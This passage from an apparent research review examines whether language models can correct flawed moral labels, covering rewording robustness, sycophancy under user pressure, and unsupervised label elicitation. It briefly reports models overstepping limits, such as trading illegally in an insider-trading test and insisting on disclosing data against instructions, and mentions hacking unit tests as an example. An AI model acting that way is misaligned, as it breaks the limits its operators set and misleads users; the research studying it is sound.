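| | Careless group | Biased group |
|---|---|---|
| Any two annotators agree | 68% | 82% |
| The majority is mistaken | 6% | 99% |
| At least four of the five agree on the mistaken label | 0.7% | 92% |

Collecting more votes improves the careless group's labels but makes the biased group's majority label more likely to be wrong. The four-of-five rule that Hendrycks and colleagues used for ETHICS would remove nearly all the careless mistakes, but it would keep 92 percent of the omissions and label them wrongly. The few people who judged the omissions correctly would look unreliable, so a method that gave less weight to people who often disagree with the rest would make the labels worse.

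Disagreement that comes from misreading or wavering may therefore do less harm than a bias that nearly everyone shares.

The same problem affects human feedback on chatbots. Maier told Dolan that asking people to rate a model's answers isn't enough to find its biases, and that researchers should also test whether its answers are consistent. Such tests work well for framing effects and the tendency to say "no", because these biases produce different answers to equivalent questions. The tests can't expose a preference for omissions in someone who excuses every omission, since that person's verdicts never conflict. A dispute about omissions shows up only if some annotators reject the distinction between acts and omissions.

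## Whether models judge similar moral cases alike

The third condition for correction is robustness, which means the student treats similar cases alike. Researchers can measure it by altering a case slightly and checking how often a model's verdict changes, without having to decide which labels are right.

### Which changes of verdict count against a model

Suppose a model excuses a man who refused to lend his brother money for rent after the brother gambled away the last loan. It should also excuse him if the story says that the brother "lost the last loan at a casino". The facts are the same, so a different verdict would count against the model. But if the story also says that the brother gave up gambling two years ago, a different verdict may be right.

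A good student therefore keeps its verdict when only the wording changes, but can change it when a morally relevant fact changes. Stability alone is not enough, since a model that answers "not wrong" to everything is also stable. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a test that doesn't require a set of correct answers. If two prompts have the same morally relevant structure, a model should identify much the same relevant features in both. Researchers still have to decide which changes to a prompt preserve that structure.

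It can be difficult to change a story's superficial details without changing anything morally relevant. One edit that van Nuenen and Sachdeva class as superficial removed the narrator's height and weight from a story about body image, where they could easily matter. Two reviewers checked 100 of the experiment's altered stories and agreed that all of them preserved the core conflict, but one found unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8.

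### The same dilemma told in different ways

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 2,939 dilemmas from the forum "Am I the Asshole?" and had one language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, write 11 altered versions of each:

- Three versions had surface edits, which removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant one.
- Two changed the viewpoint or the way the narrator asked for a verdict.
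- Six added persuasive cues, such as the narrator's guilt, friends' opinions or a claim that someone had behaved this way before.

Four other models chose among the forum's five verdicts for each version, making 129,156 judgments in total. A judgment counts as a flip if it differs from the verdict that the same model gave most often in three runs on the original.

| Model | Surface edits | Changes of viewpoint | Persuasive cues | Self-disagreement |
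|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

Surface edits probably change a few verdicts, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the flips are largely noise. They compare the flip rate of 7.5 percent with a self-disagreement rate of 8.3 percent, the share of original dilemmas on which a model's three runs did not all agree. But three runs have more chances to disagree than one. If a model wavers between two verdicts, a single new run differs from the majority of three only one third to two thirds as often as those three disagree among themselves. The comparable noise is therefore about 3 to 5.5 percent, which is below the flip rate.

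The viewpoint rewrites flipped clearly more verdicts than noise alone would, but viewpoint may not be the main reason. Retelling the story in the third person flipped 27.3 percent of verdicts. The other version kept the posts' original first person and still flipped 21.3 percent. It removed the forum's slang and ended with a question such as "Am I at fault?", and the models chose from differently named verdicts. Much of the effect may therefore come from the new question and labels, with the third person adding only about six points.

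Flips after persuasive cues are harder to assess because some cues are evidence about the narrator. A harsher verdict may be reasonable after "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way," for example. Other cues add almost no evidence. In one story, the narrator questions a girlfriend's decision to drink tea because caffeine makes her anxious, and three of the four models blamed nobody. The altered version kept the narrator's conduct the same but replaced the closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three of the four models then blamed the narrator.

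### Where verdicts flip

Verdicts flipped most often when a model had first blamed nobody, nearly as often when it had blamed everyone, and least often when it had blamed only the other person. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva give a flip rate for each verdict, but these rates are hard to reconcile with their overall rate of 12.4 percent, so only the ranking is safe to use.

Flips were also more common on dilemmas where a model's verdict varied between identical runs. The correlation was weak to moderate, ranging from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3 in the body of the paper. The abstract gives a range of 0.37 to 0.71, but the body's figures are preferable because they come with an explanation of how van Nuenen and Sachdeva kept the runs that measured variation separate from the run that defined a flip.

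A student's confidence is therefore only a partial guide to its robustness. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) studied how eleven models responded when a user challenged their answers. The effects were several times larger on items where a model was nearly undecided. But where the total effect was largest, about half of it came from items on which the model was certain. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) likewise found that GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 were decisive about its basic scenarios. They often reversed their judgments when a version stressed emotions or consequences, though some of those reversals may have been right.

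How van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for a verdict affected the models' verdicts more than most changes to the story did. On 100 unaltered dilemmas, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8 percent of verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, a separate text that tells a model how to behave, changed 22.5 percent. When the models received only the dilemma, with no request for a verdict, 55 percent changed. That figure is probably too high, because another model had to sort the free-form advice into the five verdicts, and it agreed with human raters only about half the time. Models built to reason at length before answering were not much more consistent, changing 19.4 percent of their verdicts between formats.

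The correction theorem compares different cases under one fixed way of asking, so sensitivity to the question's format doesn't reduce robustness in the theorem's sense. This sensitivity still matters after the correction, because a student that has corrected its supervisor's labels may still give the supervisor's mistaken verdict when a user simply asks for advice.

### Stability, monotonicity and decisiveness

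Rewording can have far larger effects when a model has to act. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, put nine models in three simulated jobs, each ending in a choice between two defensible options:

- At an industrial plant, a model can stop a chemical leak or obey an instruction to wait for approval. The threatened harm ranges from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school.
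- In technical support, it can recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. The extra cost ranges from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension.
- At a financial company, it can answer a question about data policy directly or send only a link, as its instructions prefer. The data range from a name and email address to medical records.

Each scenario had five levels of stakes and five wordings, and each model ran on every combination 100 times. Let p(j,k) be the share of runs in which a model takes the action at level *j* with wording *k*, and p̄(j) its average over the five wordings.

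*Stability* measures how little the wording matters. At each level, Libert and colleagues calculate the variance between wordings and subtract what chance alone would produce:

v(j) = Σₖ (p(j,k) − p̄(j))² / 4 − p̄(j)(1 − p̄(j)) / 100

S = 1 − √(average of v(j) over the levels / 0.30)

A negative v(j) counts as zero. The largest possible variance across five wordings is 0.30. Suppose a model acts 90 percent of the time under three wordings and 10 percent of the time under the other two. S is about 0.2 if this happens at all five levels, and about 0.64 if it happens at one level and the wordings agree at the other four.

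*Monotonicity* measures whether the average moves in one direction as the stakes rise:

M = |p̄(5) − p̄(1)| / Σⱼ |p̄(j+1) − p̄(j)|

If the averages are 10, 30, 20, 50 and 80 percent, the net change is 70 points and the total movement is 90, so M is about 0.78. The full formula also allows for chance, and it sets M to 1 if any reversals are no larger than chance would explain.

*Decisiveness* measures how far a model is from tossing a coin:

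D = 1 − 4 × average of p̄(j)(1 − p̄(j)) over the levels

A model that acts half the time at every level scores 0 on D, and one that acts 90 percent of the time at every level scores 0.64. A model that never acts at low stakes and always acts at high stakes scores 1, so switching from one to the other at a threshold does not lower D.

At one level of stakes, changing only the wording took Claude Sonnet 4.6 from almost never acting to almost always acting, a difference of 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models had a gap of more than 50 points between wordings for at least one level of stakes. In the financial scenario, six of the nine scored below 0.20 on decisiveness. But monotonicity was usually high, with only five of the 27 model-scenario pairs scoring below 0.9.

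Libert and colleagues also tested for the opposite failure, in which a model ignores a change that should decide the case. They added facts that made everyone involved prefer the same option. In the financial scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes insisted on giving the details even after the legal team had said the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked for the online version.

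### An orderly response beneath the noise?

Some results, but not all, look as if the models respond sensibly to stakes and wording merely adds noise. As the extra cost to the elderly customer rose, the share of the time that Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the plan fell from 96 percent to 2 percent. In the chemical scenario, every model that was not already at the ceiling became more willing to act as the danger grew.

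High monotonicity is weaker evidence than it seems, though. A model that completely ignores the stakes scores 1, because a flat line has no reversals, and most lines in the financial scenario were fairly flat. Averaging across wordings can also hide opposite trends. Suppose that as the stakes increase, a model's rate of action rises steadily from 10 to 90 percent under three of the five wordings and falls steadily from 90 to 10 percent under the other two. The average then rises steadily from 42 to 58 percent, so M is still 1. Calculating M separately for each wording would reveal the difference.

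Libert and colleagues offer two hypotheses and say their data fit both. The first is that a model has a hidden policy, a consistent way of deciding cases, and that wording introduces errors into our observations of it. If so, training the model to answer reworded cases alike could help. The second is that there is no hidden policy, because a language model's verdict inherently depends on the wording. In that case, training on outputs would not solve the problem, and developers would have to restrict how and where they use the model.

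If a student model has a hidden policy, averaging its verdicts over many wordings of a case should approximate that policy. Otherwise, the average depends on which wordings someone happened to choose, and error correction has nothing stable to recover.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) provides the best evidence for a hidden policy. Huang had ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, rate the options in 20 moral dilemmas on several numerical scales, then combined the ratings into a stance between −1 and 1. A model's stance usually differed by only 0.10 to 0.21 between forms of the rating question. Yes-or-no answers were much less stable. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, switching between "approve" and "oppose" in the question shifted answers by 0.91 out of a maximum of 1.

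Huang reconciles the two findings with a simple model. The probability that a model endorses an option is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

where θ is its stance, *m* is the push from the form of the question, and *s* is how gradually its answers change around the point of indifference. Suppose *m* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.1. With a stance of 0.1, the model endorses the option 95 percent of the time under one form and 27 percent under the other. With a stance of 0.8, it does so more than 99 percent of the time under both. A stable stance can therefore produce very unstable answers to close questions.

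This might explain the 99-point gap, but Huang changed only the question about the dilemmas, never their text. Rewording the story could change the stance itself. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) offers more direct evidence. GPT-5.2 had to choose whether to save younger or older people. It chose the young 57 percent of the time, and more often when the user expressed a preference for saving the old. This odd effect held across the original request and ten rewordings, with rates between 63 and 78 percent. Only its size varied, as one would expect if wording only added noise, but the test covered one model on one task.

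### Newer models and factual questions

Average results for newer models are much more reassuring than the worst cases. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 50 clinical dilemmas, such as whether to continue intensive care for a very premature baby. When one morally important phrase was reworded, fewer than 9 percent of answers on average departed from the model's usual choice, compared with 3 percent when the original was repeated, and the difference was not statistically significant. Reversing the phrase's meaning, for instance by making a patient prefer the other treatment, changed the models' choices much more often. The models therefore responded more to changes in meaning than to changes in wording, as a good student needs to.

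The contrast with the 99-point gap arises partly from comparing an average with an extreme, and partly from comparing a reworded phrase with a rewritten scenario. In a separate test on an insider-trading scenario, Libert and colleagues found that changing the name of the stock or the software tools had fairly weak effects on the models that sometimes broke the law, while rewording the messages had a strong effect. Three other models never traded illegally in 27,000 altered runs.

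Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten moral scenarios in two wordings each. Each model gave the same verdict on both wordings for at least nine of the ten scenarios. Ten scenarios are too few to rule out that rewording changes a model's verdict 20 percent of the time. Turning on a model's reasoning changed 1 to 9 percent of its verdicts on a set of 100 scenarios.

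Factual answers also change with the wording. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, compared models' answers to a question with their most common result across several paraphrases. GPT-4.1 took part in both this study and the forum experiment:

| Task for GPT-4.1 | Verdicts or results that changed |
|---|---|
| Forum dilemmas, surface edits | 7.3% |
| Forum dilemmas, changes of viewpoint | 17.2% |
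| Obscure facts (SimpleQA) | 13.9% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 9.1% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.1% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 4.9% |

These figures give no sign that moral verdicts are unusually unstable, except perhaps compared with mathematics, but the measures differ. Faghih and colleagues removed random variation between runs and recorded mainly whether an answer was right, wrong or missing, so they did not count a switch from one wrong fact to another. Both choices lower the factual figures. On the other hand, they reworded whole questions, while the surface edits changed a single detail or sentence.

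In their results, voting among rewordings of a question made GPT-4.1's answers more consistent but not more often right. The most common answer across wordings ranged from 3.5 percentage points less accurate to 0.1 points more accurate than the answer to the original question.

*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) tested moral and factual questions in the same way, using pressure from experts or majorities instead of rewording. On factual questions, nine models followed correct pressure more often than misleading pressure (40 versus 32 percent). On moral questions from ETHICS, they followed both about 37 percent of the time. The moral result is weak evidence because the models got only about half of the moral questions right before any pressure, no better than guessing. Annotators had found those cases clear, so something may have gone wrong in turning them into a two-option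 test.

### From flip rates to the correction bound

Flip rates put a limit on the share of non-robust cases, which cannot exceed the average disagreement between neighbors divided by the tolerance. With a tolerance of 25 percent and the flip rate for surface edits, at most

0.075 / 0.25 = 30 percent

of cases are non-robust. At 0.243, the figure for changes of viewpoint, the limit is 97 percent, which tells us almost nothing.

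Even 30 percent is barely good enough. In the earlier example, where the expansion was 0.8 and the supervisor mislabeled 10 percent of cases, the tighter formula allowed about 29 percent of cases to be non-robust. The comparison is rough because that figure assumed strict robustness.

The limit is also a worst case, reached only if all the flips occurred in 30 percent of the dilemmas, each with just over a quarter of its neighbors judged differently. If the flips were spread evenly, no dilemma would exceed the tolerance, and if they were concentrated in as few dilemmas as possible, only 7.5 percent would. The real pattern is somewhere in between. Fifty-nine percent of dilemmas had no surface flips, compared with about 39 percent expected if flips occurred at random across the three edits and four models. Three edits per dilemma are too few to estimate the share exceeding the tolerance more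 precisely.

Some features of the experiment make the models look less robust than a student would be. The flip rates include random variation between runs, which researchers could mostly remove by taking each model's most common answer. The forum's five verdicts also allow more flips than two labels would, and only 58 percent of the flips across all the altered stories changed whether the narrator was to blame.

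A more serious gap is that van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the models instructions rather than training them on a supervisor's labels. Such training could make a model more or less robust, and a more robust model would not necessarily judge better. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), training a model on its own scoring of its moral arguments reduced the share of verdicts that flipped with the order of the options from 14.3 to 6.6 percent. But the rate at which it sided with whoever told the story, even when both parties told it in turn, fell only from 45.3 to 44.0 percent.

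The neighbors in these experiments are also of limited use for correction, because they are versions of the same story. Treating them alike helps if the supervisor's mistake depends on the wording, as in the film-review test, where a paraphrase could turn a wrong label into a correct one. But a supervisor that excuses every harmful omission will give every rewording of one the same wrong label. To correct that mistake, the student would have to treat the omission like a different story in which someone actively causes the harm, and rewording experiments don't measure whether it does.

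## Training experiments on moral labels

The most direct way to test whether a student model corrects moral mistakes is to train it on flawed moral labels and compare its mistakes with the supervisor's. The results so far range from modest gains to large losses, and depend heavily on each test's design.

### The ethics datasets in the 2023 experiment

Burns and colleagues took four of their 22 language datasets from ETHICS, using those on justice, duties, virtues and well-being but not the commonsense cases. For confidentiality, they replaced the datasets' names in their plots with randomly ordered numbers, so readers can't tell which results concern ethics. This prevents a useful comparison between these four datasets and a factual one, such as their science questions.

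The medians don't show how well students did on the four moral datasets either. With 22 datasets, the median recovery is above 50 percent whenever at least 12 of them are above that level. The median could therefore have been above 50 percent even if students had recovered nothing on all four moral datasets.

In a side experiment, Burns and colleagues tested models on seven of the datasets, including the justice, duty and virtue sets, with only five correctly labeled examples in the prompt and no further training. Small models did poorly, but on many of the seven tasks the largest models did about as well as models trained on the full set of correct labels. This is indirect evidence that the largest models had already learned most of the distinctions, though the published curves average over all seven tasks, and the models may have done worse on the three moral ones.

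Burns and colleagues also warn of "pretraining leakage". Their student models were pretrained on a great deal of human writing that contains right answers, which may make those answers artificially easy to elicit. The warning applies especially to everyday morality, which people write about constantly. A student may correct a small model's judgment about a broken promise because its pretraining data included thousands of sensible judgments about such cases. It would not have this help on a question that most human writers get wrong.

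### Students that did worse than their supervisor

*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (Guo and Yang, 2024) compares supervisor and student accuracy on the commonsense cases from ETHICS, on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible ending for a passage, and on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. The table gives the supervisor's accuracy, then the student's after plain training on the supervisor's labels.

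| Supervisor → student | Moral cases | Passage endings | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → Llama 2 13B | 79.0 → 67.2% | 80.1 → 81.2% | 40.4 → 44.4% |
| Llama 2 7B → Mistral 7B | 79.0 → 73.4% | 80.1 → 84.2% | 40.4 → 50.9% |
| Llama 2 7B → Llama 3 8B | 79.0 → 60.5% | 80.1 → 78.6% | 40.4 → 44.8% |
| Mistral 7B → Llama 3 8B | 89.4 → 66.9% | 89.4 → 86.6% | 57.9 → 58.8% |

Every student beat its supervisor on the exam questions but scored 6 to 22 points below it on the moral cases. At first glance, this is the strongest evidence that moral labels are hard to correct.

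But imitation can't explain losses this large. A student that copied all of its supervisor's mistakes would have scored 79 percent. Llama 3 scored 60.5 percent, so it must have disagreed with the supervisor on at least 18.5 percent of the test cases, mostly where the supervisor was right. The same model reached 86.5 percent when Guo and Yang trained it on correct labels, so the task was not too hard for it.

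One possible cause is the minimal pairs in ETHICS, since a student that gave both cases in a pair the same answer would get exactly one of the two right. Mistaken labels may have made it harder for students to learn what separates the two cases. If so, the new mistakes would fall mainly on paired cases, which anyone with the students' answers could check. A more ordinary problem with the training could also be responsible.

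The passage endings are an imperfect comparison, even though the supervisors were almost equally accurate on them, because those questions have four possible answers and the moral cases have two. Llama 2 7B got 58 percent of the way from chance to a perfect score on the moral cases and 73 percent of the way on the passage endings. Its mistakes on the endings could also be spread over three wrong answers, whereas every mistake on a moral case supports the only other label. A student should find mistakes easier to ignore when they are spread out.

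Guo and Yang recovered much of the loss by finding out which labels the supervisor was unsure of. They put each question to the supervisor several times with the answer options in a different order. Their first method keeps only the half of the cases on which its answers varied least. Their second keeps everything but gives each label a weight in training:

weight = e^(p / 0.2) / Σ e^(p / 0.2)

Here *p* is the share of the supervisor's answers that match the label, and the sum runs over all the answers it gave. If the supervisor answers "unacceptable" four times out of five, that label gets a weight of about 0.95 and "acceptable" gets 0.05.

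With the first method, the three students of Llama 2 7B reached 81.3, 81.6 and 80.4 percent on the moral cases, using no more training examples than before. All three now beat their supervisor, recovering between 19 and 44 percent of the gap. The second method was less reliable. When trained on all the reweighted data, two of the three students beat the supervisor, by 0.6 and 1.8 points. The student of Mistral 7B stayed below its supervisor with both methods, but Mistral was already more accurate than that student's ceiling, so there was no gap to recover.

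Guo and Yang's first method shows that a student can correct some mistakes about moral cases. It may provide little evidence about contested cases, because a supervisor is probably least consistent on hard cases, which the method then removes from training. The method also can't remove a consistent bias, since a supervisor that excuses every omission will do so regardless of the order in which it reads the options.

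### Safety, toxicity and privacy policies

In *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024) tested tasks closer to what chatbot developers need, using models that were small for the time. On the safety task, the smallest GPT-2 model supervised a medium-sized one in telling safe requests from unsafe ones. The supervisor scored 0.725, the student 0.750 and the ceiling 0.863, so the student recovered 18 percent of the gap between supervisor and ceiling. When several supervisors voted on each label, the supervisor and student scores both rose by about 0.005, and recovery fell to 17 percent.

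In the toxicity task, the models continued a piece of text, and an automatic scorer rated how offensive the continuation was. The average score was 0.259 for the supervisor, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the ceiling. Ye and colleagues report that the student recovered 0.373 of the gap between supervisor and ceiling, but these averages give 0.037 / 0.059, or about 0.63. In the legal task, the models decided whether an excerpt from a privacy policy was relevant to a question, and the student again improved on its supervisor.

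None of these tasks requires much moral judgment. Offensive language can often be recognized from the words alone, and judging relevance to a question about privacy takes reading comprehension. The safety task comes closest, but Ye and colleagues had ChatGPT write safe requests because existing collections had too few, so a model could partly have learned to recognize ChatGPT's style. The results are consistent with the larger and more recent experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, in which students often improved, but by widely varying amounts.

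### Labeling without a supervisor

Newer work trains models without a supervisor. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced *Internal Coherence Maximization*, a method that searches for a set of labels in which a pretrained model can predict each label from the others and no labels contradict each other. The model then trains on those labels.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the idea with four claims:

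- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Hacking unit tests (rigging the checks on a program) is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The first two claims can't both be true, and neither can the last two. That still allows a labeling that favors honesty and correct code, one that favors lying and hacking, and two mixed ones. To choose among them, the method hides each label in turn and asks how likely the model finds it, given all the others. The score of a labeling is

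score = α × Σ log P(label | case, all other labels) − contradictions

where α is a weight that Wen and colleagues usually set at 50 to begin with. Suppose the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 when the labels favor honesty and correct code, 0.6 when they favor lying and hacking, and 0.3 when they are mixed. The scores are then about −21, −102 and −241, and the first labeling wins.

The penalty for contradictions is small beside these numbers. If all four claims were labeled "true" and the model gave each label a probability of 0.95, the predictability term would be −10. The two contradictory pairs would subtract only 4, because the formula counts each pair twice, so this labeling would still score highest, at −14. The search therefore also repairs contradictions directly. It starts with about eight cases labeled at random, adds or revises one label at a time, resolves any contradiction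 this causes, and keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, to avoid getting stuck with a poor start. On a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers, the search without the consistency rule nearly always gave everything the same label.

Models trained on these labels judged solutions to school mathematics problems with 77.0 percent accuracy, compared with 78.1 percent for models trained on correct labels. On common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9 and 92.0 percent. On the chatbot preferences, models trained on these labels reached 68.0 percent, compared with 65.5 percent for models trained on one human judgment per case. Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet in this way. On average, it matched a version trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

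Success on moral cases would be evidence that moral labels share structure inside the model. If moral verdicts were unrelated, the labels on other cases would not help the model predict the next one, and no labeling would stand out. For the method to work, the labels must also follow a distinction the model has already learned and associates with the question, not just any simple rule. Wen and colleagues made a set of paired poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and the method did no better than guessing because the model doesn't connect the sun with a poem's quality.

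This structure differs from the one in Lang and colleagues' theorem, since a single broad concept can link cases that aren't neighbors under any ordinary measure. But it fits the weaker requirement that right answers be easier for the student to learn than mistakes. When Wen and colleagues started the search with labels that were all wrong, accuracy on common misconceptions dropped only moderately, because the search revised the bad labels as it went.

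The method doesn't correct the model's own misconceptions, though. Wen and colleagues compared the method's labels with equally accurate labels whose mistakes were random, and models prompted with the method's labels always did better. They suspect that these labels fit the model's understanding of the task more closely. If so, the remaining mistakes would reflect that understanding and be systematic for that model.

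### How much the labels contribute

Part of the gain comes from seeing examples at all, not from labels predicting one another. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues put a few examples with random labels into the model's prompt, and this recovered between 53 and 93 percent of the gap between prompting with no examples and prompting with many correctly labeled ones. On the chatbot preferences, a single example with a random label came within one percentage point of using correct labels. Seeing examples apparently helps a model understand what kind of question it faces and how to answer it.

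The rest of the gain seems to depend on the labels. Shrivastava and colleagues fed the model's own answers back to it as examples for another round and made them consistent with each other, which recovered 83 to 100 percent of the gap. But the advantage of correct labels reappeared when they increased the training set from about 2,000 cases to about 30,000. Training on correct labels then improved accuracy by roughly 10 points, while the unsupervised methods they tested mostly gained nothing or fell to near chance.

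They also had trouble reproducing the original method. In one attempt on the chatbot preferences, label accuracy rose to about 75 percent and then fell to about 46 percent before the search had finished 256 cases. Without correct labels, nobody could have known when to stop the search. The consistency rule for the misconceptions dataset used the answer key to decide which answers must share a label, so the 90.9 percent result partly reflects leaked answers.

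### Results on moral cases

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied Internal Coherence Maximization to four pretrained models: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 13B. Their data included 1,024 cases from each of four parts of ETHICS and 2,024 from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million everyday moral judgments.

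On the Norm Bank sample, the method labeled at least 81 percent of cases correctly with every model. It beat the chatbot versions of the same models, even when their prompts included many human-labeled examples. On ETHICS, the gains were uneven. The table shows the accuracy of the pretrained model alone and of the method's labels, for results where Alizadeh and colleagues give both figures in their text.

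| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense cases | 65 → 86% | | 67 → 96% |
| Duties and justice | about 58 → 80% | under 80 → 94% | |
| Utilitarian comparisons | 52 → 60% | 76 → 82% | 49 → 60% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the method removed 60 percent of the mistakes on commonsense cases but only 17 percent on utilitarian comparisons. Training the models on the method's labels improved the results slightly, and on most of the ETHICS tasks these models did as well as models trained on human labels.

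Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the weak utilitarian result to the difficulty of weighing consequences for different people, but their own example hardly requires that. The narrator plays hide-and-seek with a younger brother, and the task is to judge whether it is more pleasant when the brother giggles every time he loses or when he gets tired enough to nap without whining. Such comparisons depend on small differences, and Hendrycks and colleagues filtered them less strictly than the commonsense cases. The utilitarian set may therefore contain more close calls, and the weak result would then fit the idea that correction is weakest near the boundary. But the wording of the prompt could also explain the result. Its first question is which statement is "more useful", and its next is whether the first statement is "more pleasant" than the second. A nap without whining might well be more useful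 than giggling but less pleasant.

The third test combined 38 statements about rights with 213 groups of people, producing statements such as "women have the right to equal pay". The pretrained models gave the wrong answer for 12 percent of the statements on average, the chatbots for 10 percent, and the method for 4 percent. Gains were smallest for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity.

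These statements are almost ideal for correcting a label using the labels of similar cases. The 213 versions of each statement differ only in the group they name, and all have the same correct label. If a model denies a right to homeless people but grants it to nearly every other group, its labels are harder to predict from one another than labels that treat all groups alike. The result shows that agreement among similar cases can remove a prejudice, but it can't show what happens to true exceptions, because the dataset has none.

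### When the format decides the score

A low score on ETHICS may reflect how researchers asked the question. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) gave reward models pairs of texts from ETHICS and counted how often the models scored the morally better one higher. Five leading reward models were right 84 to 98 percent of the time on duties, justice and virtues, but only 42 to 56 percent on utilitarian comparisons and 48 to 72 percent on commonsense cases, where guessing would give 50 percent.

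Both low results came largely from the format. In the utilitarian comparisons, every pair had followed the same general question. When the prompt asked for a pleasant situation instead, all five models scored between 69 and 79 percent on the standard test cases, and INF-ORM-70B rose from 42 to 69 percent. For the commonsense cases, Ghazaryan and Dönmez had paired neighboring rows of the dataset, so about half of the pairs joined two unrelated stories. INF-ORM-70B still scored 39 percent on properly matched pairs, but 99.6 percent when the prompt included an instruction.

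This makes it risky to treat the starting scores in Alizadeh and colleagues' results as measures of moral ability. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B started at 52 and 49 percent on utilitarian comparisons, about the same as guessing, but pretrained models often do badly when a prompt contains no examples. Some of the rise from 65 to 86 percent on commonsense cases may also come from the model learning what it was being asked. Prompts with randomly labeled moral cases would measure that part, as they did in Shrivastava and colleagues' experiments.

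### Agreement, leaked answers and shared prejudice

Even if the format explains none of the gain, the commonsense result concerns cases that nearly everyone judges alike, because ETHICS excludes most of the others. The Norm Bank is only partly independent evidence because its sources include the ETHICS commonsense cases. High accuracy on such data shows that a model has learned the clear cases, but it could still treat every contested case as clear.

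The models may also have seen the ETHICS labels in training, since the dataset has been public since 2020. A model trained on those labels would predict them unusually well after being shown a few. The method would then appear to have found moral structure when its success came partly from memorization. Wen and colleagues say they can't rule this out for Llama because they can't access its training data. They find it less worrying for their Claude assistant, whose training cases were certainly not in the model's pretraining data. For moral cases, the simplest remedy is to test models on stories that people wrote after the models' training ended. Researchers could also search OLMo 2's training data, which are public.

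A deeper problem is that prejudices can be as predictable as moral truths. If a model were trained only on the writings of a society in which everyone thinks a wife needs her husband's permission to work, it could confidently predict the rest of the labels from a few that follow this rule, and the labels would not contradict each other. A labeling in which some wives could work without permission would score lower. The method would therefore produce labels that match the society's view and remove the occasional dissent.

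Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found something similar in current models. They tested several unsupervised methods on political statements labeled for both factual accuracy and political leaning. Although the prompt was about accuracy, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning. In another test, they mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political value claims, such as liberal and conservative answers to the same kind of question. A good method would have been confident about the mathematics and unsure about the values, but the methods were often at least as confident about the values. One method labeled all the liberal answers as correct.

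That method feeds a model's answers back to it as examples. It is related to Internal Coherence Maximization but takes less compute, and it often produces labels of similar accuracy. Internal Coherence Maximization itself might behave differently, but its score does not distinguish a moral principle from a political loyalty. A liberal reader who agreed with the labels might take them for a success. Canavan and colleagues call such failures silent because people most want to use these methods where they have no correct labels to check the results against.

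### A matched experiment

None of these experiments isolates the effect of using moral labels, because the moral and factual tasks also differed in the number of possible answers, the supervisor's accuracy, the pattern of its mistakes and how strictly the tasks' makers had filtered the labels. A better experiment would hold these factors constant and look separately at the cases where the neighborhood explanation predicts trouble.

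Researchers would first write two new sets of questions with two possible answers each, one set moral and one factual, so that no model could have seen the answers. The sets would have the same number of questions, texts of about the same length, an even split between the two labels, and the same number of voters per test question, say 25. Researchers would keep every question, including those with close votes, and decide in advance which standard determines the right label in both sets. If they chose the majority verdict, they would also report the factual results against the answer key.

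The supervisor would need to be equally accurate on the moral and factual sets, for example 80 percent on each. Researchers could arrange this by stopping its training early on the easier set. Equal accuracy isn't enough if its mistakes are random in one set and follow a pattern in the other. The experiment should include one version with random mistakes in both sets and another with a planted bias of equal size in each, such as excusing omissions in the moral set and accepting statements with precise figures in the factual set.

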